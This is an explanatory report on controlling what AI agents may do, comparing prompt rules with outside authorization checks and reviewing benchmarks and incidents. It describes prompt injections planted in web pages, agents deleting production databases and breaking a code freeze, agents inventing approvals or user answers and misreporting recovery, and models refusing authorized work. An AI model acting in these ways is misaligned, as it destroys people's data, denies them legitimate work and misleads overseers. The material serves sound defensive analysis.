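The zeros in the last column result from the system's design. A model cannot select a tool that is not on its list, and if it guesses the name of a hidden tool, the proxy checks the call again and blocks it. Any other model would also score zero, as long as the proxy works, the tools are labelled correctly and nobody has forged the token.

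Filtering also affected legitimate work. On 140 permitted requests, Qwen succeeded 60.7% of the time with the list in its prompt and 48.6% with the forbidden tools removed. Llama improved from 77.9% to 82.1%, and Haiku stayed at about 19%. The proxy blocked no permitted calls, so Qwen's loss came from how it responded to a different set of tools. A company that adds a filter should therefore retest its agent on ordinary work.

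The two methods would not have been equal even if Llama had followed the prompt's rule in all 200 tasks, because every forbidden tool would still have worked if Llama had called it. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, recommend that evaluations examine both what agents do and which unauthorized effects remain possible.

### Checking the values in each call

A filtered tool list would not enforce the lamp company's $100 refund limit. The agent needs the refund tool to pay a customer $60, and the same tool can pay $180.

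In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) distinguishes *capability gating*, which decides which tools an agent gets, from *per-call authorization*, which judges each call by its actual values. Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, all of which are used to build agents. All of them let developers limit an agent's tools, but none, by default, checked values such as an amount or a destination account against a policy before running the tool. Format checks may reject an amount that is not a number, but they cannot detect that a correctly formatted account number belongs to a thief.

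The audit shows a gap in this software's defaults. Developers can add the missing checks themselves, and some products built on the software will have done so. The audit also did not cover what Stripe's own servers may do.

To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic sent a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain's default path carried it out in a mock payment system. A control called ScopeGate then blocked the same call because the account was not on the operator's list. ScopeGate also checks that the policy covers the tool, that the amount is within a ceiling, and that the call is protected against accidental repetition if it needs to be. It blocks any call that fails a check.

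Outside checks can have bugs too. An early version of ScopeGate accepted "not a number", a value computers use for undefined results, as an amount because it is never greater than the ceiling. Testing exposed the mistake, and the corrected check accepts only a finite number between zero and the ceiling. It always gives the same answer for the same amount and ceiling, whatever the customer's letter says.

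The ceiling must come from somewhere the model cannot influence. Text that the model reads may hide an instruction, known as an *injection*. Mellafe Zuvic writes that if the model also supplied the limits for its own call, "the same injection that corrupts the call could corrupt the scope".

Mellafe Zuvic would also bar model output from the policy at every earlier stage, including when people write it in advance. Amazon Web Services is less strict. Its *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* lets developers generate formal rules from a plain-language description, then log the rules' decisions on live traffic before enforcing them. The stricter approach seems unnecessary for a short rule such as a refund limit, which a finance manager can read and adopt in seconds. It makes more sense for a policy so long that the manager would approve it without reading it.

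### A prompt rule and an outside check on the same attack

Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, compared a rule in the prompt with a check of this kind. The test used agents working in a web browser where the user was already signed in. An attacker planted text on a page the agent needed to read, trying to make the agent either approve another party's access to the user's account or register an outside address to receive the account's billing data. With no defence, the attack succeeded in all 73 runs.

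Hossen then added an instruction to the prompt of an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, stating that only the user's task, not text on web pages, could authorize a grant of access. The attack still succeeded in 7 of 10 runs. With the same instruction, only 1 in 10 attacks succeeded on another version of the pages, which labelled the parties more openly. Ten runs give only a rough estimate, and the 95% interval for the higher rate is 35% to 93%. But a company that had tested the instruction only on the more openly labelled pages would have thought it far more reliable than it was.

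With the outside check, the service had a record of exactly what the user's task authorized, such as access for one named application to one named account. It received this record before the agent started and compared each request with it. The agent was still misled into sending the forbidden request in all 70 attack runs, but the service rejected every one. The service also allowed the action in all 73 runs where the user had asked for it.

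These perfect scores depend on a correct record. Hossen's program for reading the user's task recognized only two fixed forms of request and treated everything else as authorizing nothing. Real users write things like "finish the billing setup", and a person or a program has to turn that into a list of permitted actions. A user who left out the address to register would also have to repeat the request with the address included.

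### Official and industry guidance

Most guidance for developers, including OWASP's and Android's advice on excessive agency, calls for enforcing access rules outside the prompt. According to AWS, "Authorization implemented only through prompt instructions is insufficient", because attackers can manipulate prompts. AWS recommends an outside check that runs before the tool does, "regardless of how the agent arrived at the call". It has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells a product that performs such checks.

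*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the AI industry body Frontier Model Forum, reaches a similar conclusion with more reservations. It says that limits on tools and actions placed outside the agent's "reasoning loop" are valuable because nobody can override them by manipulating what the model reads. But it warns that fixed limits alone may not balance security and usefulness well. It suggests adding AI classifiers that flag attacks, and notes that one control developers already use is training models to rank conflicting instructions.

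### Newer models follow instructions better

Developers train models to give the system prompt priority over a user's message, and a user's message priority over text from tools. This *instruction-priority training* gives models practice with conflicting instructions. *IH-Challenge* (2026) presents a dataset for it and shows an attack in which the attacker labels a passage as a system instruction and gives it a higher priority number than the real one, much as Uppala's users claimed to be the CFO. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites earlier evidence that merely stating the order of priority in the prompt often helps little when instructions conflict.

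The training has brought large improvements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model withstood 99.99% of attempts by users to override higher-priority instructions. It also withstood 99.79% of attacks hidden in outside content, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. The security firm Gray Swan measured the chance that at least one of 15 attempts at the same attack would succeed, which was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reports similar progress. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. On a Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

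Clear rules in the prompt also affect how these models behave. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to be switched on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, the model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

OpenAI also used workplace tasks designed to cause mistakes to test a confirmation policy, instructions that tell the agent when to stop and ask the user. With the policy, the share of relevant tests in which the agent made unauthorized transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra.

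Uppala's and Hossen's failure rates are therefore a poor guide to the best current models, and a company should write its rules in the prompt. Whether those rules are enough depends on how much the remaining failures would cost. If the lamp company received 1,000 hostile letters and its agent withstood 99.79% of them, about two would succeed. Those two could cost up to $200 if the payment service refuses anything over $100, or up to $10,000 if the agent's credentials allow refunds of up to $5,000.

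High scores on simple conflicts also don't guarantee high scores on complicated ones, such as those in a company where a finance manager, supervisors, shop staff and customers all give an agent instructions. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tested thirteen models on instructions with many levels of priority. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, followed them correctly 42.7% of the time, although human checks suggested that at least 80% was attainable. GPT-5.4 scored 39.4%, even though OpenAI had reported more than 99% for GPT-5 on tests with two levels. GPT-6 Astra is newer than these models and may do better.

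### Refusing too much

A model can also fail by refusing what its principal has allowed. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of failure with 135 pairs of scenarios. In most of them, an agent read documents for a user at a fictional consulting firm. The two scenarios in a pair contained the same request and differed in only one fact, such as whether the user had permission or whether a verified colleague had written the document. The model had to carry out the request in one scenario and refuse it in the other, so a model that always refused would score zero.

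Across ten leading models from spring 2026, models refused 86% of unauthorized requests when the prompt gave the user's permissions and labelled the source of each document, up from 40% without that information. They still failed to complete 37% of authorized requests, about as many as before. GPT-5.4 and three others refused at least 98% of unauthorized requests but completed only 33% to 61% of authorized ones. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of authorized requests but refused only 32% of unauthorized ones. Part of the shortfall in completed requests came from the test's limit of five turns per run, and excluding the runs that hit this limit raises the completion rate to 66.7%.

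Siu and colleagues also calculated that if software had blocked every unauthorized call, the models would have handled both halves correctly in 63% of pairs, compared with 49% without the block. An outside check cannot do better than that, because it can only allow or refuse the calls a model makes, and the models failed to make many of the calls they should have made.

Even when other software enforces the access rules, a company has a reason to keep a copy in the prompt, because the information can help a model complete authorized requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 31.9% of authorized requests with no information about permissions and 60.0% with full information, though most models gained much less. The copy also has to be hard to imitate. When Siu and colleagues placed a false permission or a false source label inside a document, models acted on it in 25 of 300 runs, although six of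 the ten models never did.

### Whether agents can state their permissions

No published experiment appears to have compared the permissions agents report when asked with the policy that software enforces, but there is some indirect evidence.

Siu and colleagues examined 500 cases in which models failed to carry out an authorized request. In 12% of them, the model claimed to lack an authorization, although nothing in the system indicated this. Such claims made up 4% of failures when models saw only the source labels, and 15% when they also saw the list of permissions, because some models misread the list. If the 15% share is typical, models with the correct list wrongly denied their own authority on about one authorized request in 18. The lamp company can still hold a refund when its agent says it isn't authorized to issue one, but a supervisor should then check the refund table before anyone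 turns the customer away.

Agents also describe forbidden actions as permitted. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) studied 227 actions by four older models that broke the policy and 667 that complied with it. The models told the customer something false that made the action look permitted before 26% of the violations and before none of the compliant actions. In two of the attack runs that Hossen's service blocked, the agent said in its final answer that the access had been approved.

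None of this measures how accurately an agent can describe its permissions when asked. A researcher could test that by giving an agent a list of rules, asking it about several hundred possible calls, and comparing each answer with the enforcement point's decision. The researcher could then change the enforced rules without editing the prompt and ask again, to see whether the agent checks for changes or repeats its old list.

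## Looking up authorization in company records

The lamp company's refund limit fits in one line of a system prompt. A larger company may have hundreds of pages of policy, and records of approvals, customer consents and verified suppliers that change every day. Its agent has to find the rule that governs each request, then the facts the rule depends on. The software that runs the agent may not supply either. Siu and colleagues traced the code of OpenClaw and three related open-source systems for running agents, and found that none gave the model a list of what the current user may do.

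*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested whether agents can find and apply this information themselves. Its agents could open records and send payments for many people, much as Hardy's compiler could write to files its users could not. An agent's access therefore did not show that the person making a request was entitled to the same access.

### One request in two worlds

In one task, an employee asks an accounts-payable agent to pay an invoice to a new recipient. Under company policy, the agent may open the recipient's confidential bank record and make the payment only if the recipient has passed verification.

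Zhao and Lin built two versions of the company with the same request, tools, policies and records, except that the verification record shows a pass in the first and a failure in the second. In the first, the agent should read the policy, confirm the verification, open the bank record and pay. In the second, it should stop at the failed verification and refuse.

Before the agent looks anything up, it has the same information in both worlds. If someone asked it then whether it may pay this invoice, it would give the same answer in both, and either answer would be wrong in one of them. Guessing helps only a little. If the agent pays with probability *p* in each world, it gets both right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relied on the same property in an earlier set of 263 paired tasks.

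Zhao and Lin also checked that the wording did not reveal the answer. A classifier that saw only the starting text got half of the individual cases right and no pairs right.

To pass a pair, an agent must complete the authorized request and do nothing forbidden in either world. The benchmark scores the agent from a log of its tool calls, because the agent's final message can omit a violation. For example, an agent might open the bank record at the same time as the policy, discover that verification had failed, and correctly refuse to pay. It would already have read bank details it had no permission to see.

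The benchmark counts a read as a violation only if it was actually forbidden, so an agent that opens the bank record without checking is not penalized if verification had succeeded.

### Reading too early and refusing too much

The main test had 100 tasks, written in Chinese, on matters such as payment fraud, privacy and access to other people's records. In 42 of them, which Zhao and Lin call *access-gated*, policy restricted what the agent could read. Policy restricted an action, such as a payment or an export, in the other 58 tasks and in most of the access-gated ones. The table shows six of the 11 model configurations that Zhao and Lin ran.

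| Model | Pairs passed | Forbidden reads only | Forbidden actions | Authorized requests completed | Authorized requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6.2 Astra | 59.8% | 5.7% | 2.0% | 66.8% | 31.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 59.3% | 34.3% | 0.0% | 91.7% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.0% | 34.7% | 0.0% | 85.3% | 12.3% |
| GPT 6.2 Sol | 45.1% | 9.3% | 1.2% | 54.3% | 45.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27.3% | 34.0% | 1.5% | 59.0% | 39.5% |
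| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 12.0% | 26.0% | 35.9% | 63.1% | 32.2% |

GPT 6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon are effectively tied, but they fail in opposite ways. Neon never took a forbidden action, though in about a third of the unauthorized worlds it read something it should not have before refusing the request. Astra rarely read too early, but it refused almost a third of the legitimate work. On the access-gated tasks, Astra passed 72.2% of pairs and Neon passed 10.3%; on the other tasks, Astra passed 50.9% and Neon passed 94.8%.

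Which model is better therefore depends on how much a company minds the reads. If the reads did not count against a model, Neon would pass 92.7% of pairs and Astra 64.8%. Zhao and Lin count them because nobody can undo a read, and because least privilege treats unnecessary access as a violation in itself. Counting them seems right for medical files or bank details, but a small firm that already lets its agent see every supplier's record could reasonably prefer Neon.

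The scores are also low partly by design. Zhao and Lin used trial runs to decide which tasks to keep. After seeing the results for all 11 configurations, they replaced five of the easier tasks with five that no model had passed, which lowered every score by 1 to 5 percentage points. The best score, 59.8%, therefore doesn't estimate how often an agent would get authorization right in an ordinary office.

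### Acting before the evidence is in

The agents committed violations in 1,115 of the 3,082 runs in unauthorized worlds. Zhao and Lin sorted these by what the agent had seen when it went wrong:

- 78.3% were premature reads, in which the agent opened a protected record before checking the condition for opening it. Four out of five of these happened at the agent's very first step.
- 12.4% were unverified writes, such as a payment or disclosure made before the agent had enough evidence. The two Doubao-Seed configurations accounted for most of them.
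- 9.3% were wrong decisions made after the agent had enough evidence to decide correctly.

These shares depend on the mix of tasks. Twelve of the tasks came from an early batch that did not restrict reads, and every violation in that batch was an unverified write or a wrong decision.

Acting in the wrong order can do more damage when the first step changes something. Liu and colleagues observed agents that had to cancel a traveller's flight and rebook them on the next one. The agents cancelled the flight first, then found no suitable seat and told the traveller so.

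In 66.0% of the failures in authorized worlds, the agent never looked at the record that would have settled the question. GPT 6.2 Astra and Sol read the policy before acting in 93% of runs, but often stopped before finding the fact that permitted the work. The Gemini models searched widely and nearly always found that fact, but these searches also led them to open protected records.

Agents did much better when they found the deciding facts. In runs where they found them before acting, the four best configurations avoided harm in 97% to 100% of unauthorized worlds, but completed only 75% to 92% of authorized work. These runs may have been the easier ones, so the figures alone do not show that finding the rule is harder than applying it.

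### Naming the checks

To separate the two skills, Zhao and Lin wrote 24 new tasks in English and finalized them before running any model. Half were access-gated. Four models attempted each pair three times under each of three conditions. In the first, they received only the request. In the second, they also received a checklist of about 60 words that listed the relevant policy and the conditions to confirm, but did not show whether those conditions were met. For the invoice, such a checklist would tell the agent to confirm that the recipient was verified, without revealing the result. In the third, the models received the full policy and the deciding records.

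On the 12 tasks with no restricted reads, all four models passed every pair, with or without help. They could find facts in company systems when looking was harmless. The access-gated tasks gave a different result:

| Model | Request only | With the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 6.2 Astra | 86.1% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 58.3% | 100% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 30.6% | 97.2% |

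Once they were told what to check, the models found the facts and applied the rules almost without error, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to leave more decisions to agents. This includes Doubao-Seed, which had failed more than two-thirds of the pairs without help. A company that required every rule to be coded before an agent could use it would waste this ability.

But the checklists came from people who already knew which policy governed each task. The models applied policies that others had written and pointed them to, and were much worse at anticipating which policy was relevant without that help. A company that lets an agent define its own permissions depends on this weaker skill, because the agent has to recognise that a restriction exists before it can report it.

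The experiment was small, and Opus's improvement on its 12 tasks amounts to four tasks' worth of runs. When Zhao and Lin analysed all 24 tasks and corrected for multiple comparisons, only Doubao-Seed's gain remained statistically significant. But all four models improved, and every violation they committed without help was a premature read, so the explanation is plausible.

Zhao and Lin did not try a general instruction to check authorization first, which would be much less work than writing a checklist for each kind of task. The experiment also could not show whether a checklist reduces excessive caution, because none of the four models refused any legitimate work in these 24 tasks. A checklist might help Astra, which in the main test often stopped before reaching the record that permitted the request.

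Supplying the full policy and records brought no measurable improvement over the checklist, which had left almost no room for any. It did reduce Astra's average number of tool calls in unauthorized worlds from 3.79 to 1.99.

### Long rules, missing facts and missing rules

The policies in those 24 tasks were short, averaging 214 words together with the deciding records. In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) gave agents a bank's 698 documents on products and procedures and asked them to handle customers' requests. The best agent completed 25.5% of the tasks. The best score rose to only 39.7% when the researchers gave agents exactly the documents each task required.

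Models have improved since then, and Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* lists a top score of 51.3%, for Qwen3.8 Max. The tasks needed more than nine tool calls on average, and many failures were probably unrelated to permission. Still, an agent that has the right pages of a long manual may not follow them correctly.

Sometimes the records an agent normally uses leave out the fact that matters. *EpiSEM-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in this situation with 300 paired tasks. In one example, a user asks for a payment of $42,800, and the approver's limit is $30,000 in one version and $50,000 in the other. The researchers hid facts like this limit from the ordinary tools but gave agents an audit tool that returned all of them. An agent succeeded if it used the audit tool in both versions, then held back in one and went ahead in the other.

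DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did best, at 58.4%. Qwen3-14B, a small model, completed 94.7% of the permitted requests but first obtained the missing facts in only 15.4%. In the rest, the request just happened to be allowed. A company that looked only at completed payments would think this agent understood its limits. MiMo-V2.5-Pro often obtained the facts but then failed to act on them properly. Most of the models were small or inexpensive, so the best current models may do better.

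An agent cannot look up a rule that nobody has written. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026) deleted the clause that named the team responsible for exporting audit logs. Agents should have left the team field alone or passed the request to a person. Agents built by six of the seven systems failed every one of these requests. They sent the work to a team named only in a retired note and told customers it had gone there. If the lamp company's refund table omitted gift cards, its agent might similarly follow an old rule that the finance manager had withdrawn.

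Models can also override a rule they have been given. Siu and colleagues examined 500 failures on authorized requests. In 22% of them, the model refused because the material was sensitive, with explanations such as "this is HR data", and cited nothing about who had permission. It applied its own idea of what should be off limits instead of the company's list. In some of these cases the prompt did not include the user's permissions, but such refusals still made up 18% of the failures when it did.

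### Putting the check in the records system

Zhao and Lin describe an agent's judgement as "one layer of defense alongside technical enforcement". Technical enforcement is necessary here because an agent can read a bank record too early. The system that holds the bank records could refuse to open one until the verification record shows a pass. As with the refund limit, filtering the agent's tools would not be enough, because whether a read is allowed depends on the recipient.

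Such a check would work even if the agent didn't know the restriction existed. It could also show the agent what to look up, as the checklist did. Zhao and Lin suggest that tools display the conditions for access alongside the records. A refused call could return a message that the recipient still needs verification under the payment policy.

Someone at the company would still have to review the legitimate payments that an overcautious agent refuses, and the log of tool calls would help. If the log shows that the agent never opened the verification record, the agent stopped looking too soon, and its refusal is not evidence that the payment was unauthorized.

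## The PocketOS database deletion and what agents say about their permission

A check in a records system works only as well as the permissions it reads. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental firms. The company hosting the database had checked the agent's request and accepted it. The agent later wrote that it had broken its own rules, and this "confession" became the best-known part of the story.

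### What happened

PocketOS was using the AI coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine job in *staging*, a test copy of the system that customers do not use, when it ran into mismatched credentials. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a *volume*, a block of storage, at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway.

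To do this, the agent needed a *token*, a string of characters that shows a service which account a request comes from. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a single request to delete the volume, which held the *production* (live) database. This also deleted the backups attached to the volume. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

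The next morning, customers arrived at the counters of rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway agrees on the central facts. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, its engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. Cursor and Anthropic appear not to have commented. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* that ABC News asked both for comment, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* includes no statement from either.

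### The date and the recovery

The deletion happened on Friday, April 24. Crane posted the statement on Saturday, April 25, and wrote that the agent had deleted the database "yesterday afternoon". Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* and the AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page also give April 24. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but April 25 was a Saturday, and the same article places April 23 one day before the incident. Leib calls Sunday the day after the incident, but it was two days after.

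Reports disagree about the recovery because the situation changed over the weekend. On Saturday, PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup, and Railway could not say whether it could recover anything newer. On Sunday, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacted Crane. Cooper and Crane both told ABC News that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of that contact. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data". Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface.

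More than a week later, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) still reported that PocketOS had recovered from the three-month-old backup, but it also quoted Railway as saying that it had restored the data. PocketOS used the old backup first, and the full recovery followed. Railway told Chandler that much of the delay happened because a support engineer thought somebody was already handling the case. PocketOS had a weekend of disruption but did not permanently lose three months of records.

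### Who thought what was permitted

Before the deletion, there were four different accounts of what the agent could or should do:

| Account | What it implied about deleting the production volume |
|---|---|
| Written rules given to the agent | Forbidden unless the user asked |
| The agent's guess, as it later described it | The deletion would affect only staging |
| Crane's belief about the token | Impossible, because the token was for managing domains |
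| Railway's record of the token | Allowed |

Only Railway's record affected the outcome.

The written rules included "never guess" and a ban on destructive or irreversible *git* commands unless the user requested them. Crane says the wording the agent quoted is consistent with Cursor's published system prompt and PocketOS's own project rules. Git tracks versions of code, but the agent deleted the volume with a web request. A sensible reader would still apply the rule, since deleting a database is worse than overwriting code. But software that enforced the rule exactly as written, by blocking dangerous git commands, would have let the request through. Claude Code's old rules had a similar gap, which allowed secret keys to be sent out with *ping*.

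If the agent really guessed that it was deleting only test data, asking Crane for approval might not have helped. It could have asked, "May I delete the staging volume?", and Crane might have agreed. Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as an approval by text message. That would be much safer if Railway wrote the message from its own records and named the volume and the environment, because the person approving the request could then see the agent's mistake.

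Crane was also wrong about the token. PocketOS kept it in an ordinary file because nobody there realised it could delete volumes. Railway's software had no information about what Crane had meant the token to do. It carried out the request because, in its records, the token gave access to everything in the account.

The token gave the agent a capability that no principal had meant to authorize it to use, much as the licence Tymshare gave its compiler let it overwrite the billing records.

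### Whose fault the token was

This incident is strong evidence that moving permissions outside the model is not enough. Railway's check was outside the model, where text in the agent's prompt could not alter it, but it correctly enforced a bad permission. A model given a careless rule in its prompt has some chance of catching the mistake, whereas an API that accepts a valid token does not check whether the request makes sense.

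Crane and Railway disagree about who was careless. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root", with unlimited access. Abdelwahab answers that narrower tokens did exist, some limited to one workspace and others to a single environment within one project. But Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious, and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required.

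A token limited to staging should have stopped this deletion, but it would not have solved the whole problem if Crane needed to manage domains for the live service. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes are limited in where they work but not in which operations they can perform, so a token for managing production domains might still be able to delete a production volume. Railway does offer finer permissions through a separate login system for third-party apps. Least privilege would require similar limits for a token kept on a developer's machine.

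Railway's dashboard also waited 48 hours before deleting a volume, so a user could change their mind, but the older API endpoint that the agent called deleted the volume at once. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API. The delay gives users time to reverse a mistaken deletion, but it doesn't determine who may delete a volume.

Other owners have responded to similar accidents by changing the systems around their agents. In March 2026, according to Chandler, a Claude Code agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club while trying to remove duplicates it had created. The founder, Alexey Grigorev, added more backups, daily tests of whether they could be restored, and settings that block deletion.

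Such accidents still happen with newer models. *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* (Antipov, 2026) describes a July case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live environment for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data. *I broke something* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in September that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised.

### The agent's explanation

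Crane asked the agent afterward why it had deleted the database. The agent quoted its rules, said it had guessed instead of checking, and concluded, "I violated every principle I was given". Crane presents this answer as "the agent on the record, in writing".

Much of the reply repeats facts that Crane could check elsewhere. The conversation shows whether anyone requested a deletion. PocketOS's settings contain its project rules. Gizmodo also concluded that the two rules in the reply were apparently instructions the agent had received. A full log of tool calls would show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation. The conversation, settings and log are better evidence of these facts than the reply.

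By contrast, the reply is the only source for the agent's statement that it guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only." That statement deserves the least confidence of any part of the reply, even though Crane would learn the most about the cause from it.

A language model writes its reply by continuing the text it has been given. When Crane asked for an explanation, that text could include the task, the rules, the deletion request and the result. The model could use these to write a convincing explanation, whether or not that explanation described what led to the deletion. If somebody gave the same conversation to another model that had deleted nothing, presented the actions as that model's own, and asked why it had deleted the database, it would probably write a similar confession.

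The agent also wrote its reply with hindsight. It said it had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume, which was an obvious check to mention once the production data was gone. This doesn't show that the agent had made a wrong assumption about the two environments beforehand, because it may never have considered the difference between them.

How people ask can also affect the answer. Live Science points out that agents can be sycophantic, so an agent may agree with a displeased user and admit to more than it did. Answers also vary by chance. Creative Collaboration's *Why it’s a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025) notes that a model may describe its own capabilities slightly differently each time it receives the same prompt. If Crane had asked five times, the agent might have given more than one reason. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted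 our production database”* advised readers to be skeptical of the details because some of them came from the chatbot itself.

The agent's explanation may still contain some real information about the cause, since Lindsey found in experiments that models can sometimes detect their own internal states. Any reasoning the agent wrote out before it sent the request would be better evidence, because the outcome could not have shaped it. PocketOS could also test the agent's guess by rebuilding the situation with dummy data and running the agent a hundred times, clearly labelling the volume as production in half of the runs. If the agent deleted the volume much less often in the labelled runs, confusion about the environment would be a plausible cause. Studies of self-prediction suggest that this test would be more informative than asking the agent what it would do.

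An agent's statement *before* it acts can be just as misleading. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands.

### Replit: a false statement about recovery

A similar accident nine months earlier shows how a false self-report can make the aftermath worse. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from the coding company Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which was supposed to prevent any changes. When he questioned the agent, it said it had run unauthorised commands and had panicked when database queries came back empty.

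Lemkin's freeze was an instruction to the agent, and nothing outside the agent enforced it. He later wrote that apps like Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his complaint that the agent broke the freeze again seconds after he posted this. At PocketOS, the permission set outside the agent was far too broad, whereas Lemkin had no outside control on the action he most wanted to prevent.

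The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back because it had destroyed every version. But when Lemkin tried the rollback, it worked. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start documentation already said that a rollback reverses database changes. Lemkin could have settled the question by reading that page or trying the feature, but he initially believed the agent.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data. But the agent overstated how permanent the damage was, although people often worry that agents will play down their mistakes. An agent's apology may be a reason to investigate, but not to trust the factual claims that come with it.

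Lemkin had also pressed the agent for admissions. He asked it to rate the severity of its actions on a 100-point scale and, according to Goedecke's *Do not yell at the language model*, had it write a grovelling apology to Replit's support team. Goedecke thinks forcing a model to admit mistakes is a really bad idea. It is unclear whether this pressure contributed to the false statement about recovery. Fortune reports that Lemkin suspected the agent had either made up the answer or lacked information about the available recovery options.

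Masad said Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones, improve its rollback system, and build a mode in which the agent could plan without touching live code. With separate databases, it matters much less whether the agent thinks a freeze applies, because an agent working on the development copy cannot reach the live data.

### How often agents make false claims about approval

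Deleted databases attract attention, so a list of them is weak evidence of how often agents misrepresent their permissions in ordinary work. Transluce, an AI research organisation, looked for misconduct in 8,600 real coding sessions, drawn from a public dataset and its own use of agents. One model checked each transcript against detailed criteria. A second model then looked for an innocent explanation for every severe case.

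Of the public sessions, 1.8% contained a severe case of what Transluce calls *overselling*, in which an agent makes its work sound more complete or better checked than it is. Some agents claimed that a review had passed before it finished, or invented a person's approval. Overselling also includes other false claims, such as reporting tests that the agent never ran, so the rate for false approvals alone is probably lower.

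In one session, a planning agent was supposed to ask the user questions and record the answers for other agents to follow. The question tool was broken, and all sixteen calls came back empty. The agent invented specific answers, wrote them into a file of decisions and saved it to the project. The user then asked where the answers had come from. Other agents reading the file would have taken it as a record of what the user wanted, although the user had decided none of it. If the answers had to go into the file directly from the question tool, the file would have been empty and somebody would have noticed.

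The 1.8% figure is a rough estimate because the judging models had only the transcript, which sometimes did not show how much a false statement mattered. Transluce also warns against using this data to compare models, because people used different models for different tasks.

A larger study suggests that false reports may be falling more slowly than other failures. Vaughan (2026) summarises work by Tang and others on 20,574 coding sessions. Overall failure rates fell as models improved, but broken constraints and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of the remaining failures. This doesn't support Vaughan's conclusion that "obedience gets worse", because the number of these failures can still fall. If failures fell from 100 to 50 per thousand sessions while the share involving false reports rose from 10% to 15%, false reports would fall from 10 to 7.5 per thousand. The study identified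 failures through developers' corrections and complaints, so it would miss a false report that nobody noticed.

Agents can also make false claims before they act, which make the action look permitted. The airline customer service agents that Fayyazi and colleagues studied did this before 26% of forbidden changes and no allowed ones. For example, an agent might say the customer had booked within the last 24 hours when this was untrue. The rate ranged from 21% for o4-mini to 33% for GPT-4.1. Correcting for cases the judging model had probably missed raised the overall estimate to about 40%.

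When a change is allowed, the agent has a true justification available and doesn't need a false one, so the contrast with the allowed changes is less striking than it looks. The comparison also doesn't establish that the agents were lying. An agent that misread the booking date would produce the same pattern by telling the customer the wrong date and then making the forbidden change. Fayyazi and colleagues describe the agents as fabricating the authorization, but the 26% would include honest errors as well as deliberate inventions.

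Either way, a supervisor who read only the conversation would see what looked like a good reason for a forbidden change. Suppose the lamp company allows refunds only within 30 days, and its agent writes, about an older order, "You ordered this last week, so I can refund you." The supervisor would have no reason to object. The payment service could check the order date in its own records and catch the mistake, whatever its cause.

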